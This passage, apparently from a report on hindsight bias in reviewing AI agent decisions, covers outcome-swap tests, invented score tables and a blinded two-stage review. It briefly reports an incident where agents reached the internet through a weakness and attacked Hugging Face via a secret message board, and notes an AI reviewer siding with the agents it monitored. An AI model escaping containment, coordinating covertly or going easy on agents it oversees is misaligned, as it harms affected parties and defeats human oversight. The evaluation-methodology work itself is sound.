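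In a follow-up on probability problems, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 points, while using those weights in the average made almost no difference. So the request itself seems to have changed the estimates. Averaging removes errors that differ between estimates, but if all five come from a model that knows the outcome, they can share a hindsight bias that averaging doesn't remove.

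### The outcome-swap test

Remedies work differently for different evaluators, so a team should measure how much knowing the outcome changes its own evaluators' scores. It can write a good and a bad ending for each of a set of decision records and compare the scores. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used such a design in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, where groups of doctors discussed a real psychiatric case whose ending was given as a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

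To get numbers, the team subtracts the score with the bad ending from the score with the good one, and averages the differences. Here are invented scores out of 10 for six records:

| Decision | Good ending | Bad ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the backup | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Makes the backup | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks which order the customer means | 8 | 8 | 0 |
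| Deletes a folder that looks like a duplicate | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Restarts a service at a busy time | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| **Average** | **6.3** | **4.3** | **2.0** |

The standard deviation of the differences is about 1.3, so with six records the 95% interval for the average difference runs from roughly 0.7 to 3.3. Six records are enough to show that this evaluator reacts to endings. The team would need about 50 records to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.5.

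Human evaluators should see only one ending of each record, because they may remember their first score. A model should score each version in a new session. Adding the neutral version described earlier shows how much each ending shifts the score. If the neutral average is 6.0, bad endings lower the score by 1.7 and good ones raise it by only 0.3, so this evaluator's bias is mainly a risk in incident reviews.

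The average can also hide errors that cancel out. If, after a success, an evaluator scores one careful agent 3 points too high and another 3 points too low, the average difference is zero. Christian and Mazor make the same point about favouritism, that being unfair to one person doesn't compensate for being unfair to another. The team should also average the absolute differences and compare the result with how much scores vary when nothing changes.

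Zero is the right answer only when the record is complete. Take the earlier case of a reviewer who sees nothing but results, where half of all decisions are bad and a failure raises that probability to 80%, while a success lowers it to 46%. Suppose a good decision deserves 8 and a bad one 3. The best estimate of the score is then

- after a failure: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0
- after a success: 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 3 ≈ 5.7

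A perfectly rational reviewer would show a difference of 1.7. If the team's records were that bare, most of the measured 2.0 could be sound inference, and training the evaluator to show no difference would make its judgments worse. If the records were complete, the whole 2.0 would be an error. A complete record must show how strongly the evidence supports each outcome, so the safest test records state the risk explicitly.

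### A two-stage review

A company can combine several of these methods in one procedure. Researchers have tested some of the parts, but they apparently haven't tested the whole procedure on AI incidents.

1. Someone who won't judge the case prepares the file. It contains the agent's trajectory up to the action, the tools and documents available at the time, and any forecast the agent logged. It leaves out the ending, the severity rating and the name of the incident.
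2. The same person adds files from uneventful runs of similar tasks. If every file comes from an accident, the reviewer knows that each case ended badly, and sealing the file hides only how badly.
3. The reviewer writes down the agent's options, the risk of each, any check that was worth making and a score. The company locks these answers.
4. The reviewer learns the outcome and may change the score. The log keeps both scores and the reason for the change.
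5. A second person reviews the reasons.

The last step needs rules. Suppose three reviewers lower their scores after learning that data was lost:

| Sealed score | Final score | Reason | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | The agent had received a disk warning that the file left out | Adds the warning and gives the sealed file to a new reviewer |
| 6 | 5 | "I now think the evidence supported a 1.7% risk, not 1.25%" | Accepts the change if the arithmetic justifies it |
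| 8 | 5 | "It should have seen this coming" | Keeps the 8 unless the reviewer can point to a cue |

Sending the corrected file to a new reviewer separates the effect of the warning from the effect of knowing about the loss. If the new reviewer also gives a 3, the warning justified the change. If the new reviewer gives a 6, most of the drop probably came from knowing the outcome.

The log becomes more useful over time. If scores fall by 1.5 points on average after bad outcomes and rise by 0.2 after good ones, the company should look closely at the reasons. This comparison is less conclusive than a swap test, because real accidents sometimes reveal missing facts.

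Adding one uneventful run for each incident roughly doubles the work. At half an hour a file, ten extra files take five hours to review, plus preparation time. That is reasonable when deciding whether to withdraw a model, but not for every failed refund. For routine checks, using an AI judge with a record properly cut off at the time of the decision takes much less time.

### What blinding loses

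People discover some facts only because something went wrong. Before the attack on Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI knew about the second weakness that let agents reach the internet. A sealed file assembled from what the staff thought relevant on 7 July wouldn't mention that weakness or any early trace of it in the logs. A blinded reviewer might then judge fairly but from an incomplete file. The investigators who look for causes therefore need to know everything, and should pass any new evidence about what was knowable to the person who prepares the sealed file.

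Hiding the outcome can also remove a bias that was offsetting another one. METR found that its AI reviewer often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Such a reviewer may be too lenient, and knowing about the damage may offset some of that leniency. A company that blinds this reviewer without correcting the leniency could get worse verdicts. It can check for leniency by giving the reviewer a few records of decisions that were clearly bad whatever their outcome.

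Blinding fails for notorious incidents. Anyone qualified to review the Hugging Face attack has probably read about it, and later models may learn about it in training. Changing the names wouldn't help much, since a file describing 1,200 agents on a secret message board is easy to recognise. Leaving the message board out of the file would remove some of the evidence the verdict depends on.

A heavier disguise can still help test what was foreseeable. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets read reports resembling those available before the 1973 Yom Kippur War and estimate the likelihood of an attack. The trainers change the reports only enough to hide their origin. According to former members of the service whom Gordon knew, the cadets fail year after year to predict the war, although Israelis widely regard the surprise as an intelligence failure. The account is second-hand,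 and trainees may lack knowledge that senior officers had in 1973. A company could run a similar exercise with engineers who haven't worked on the incident, and ask them at the end whether they recognised it. If most of them did, their answers don't show what was foreseeable.
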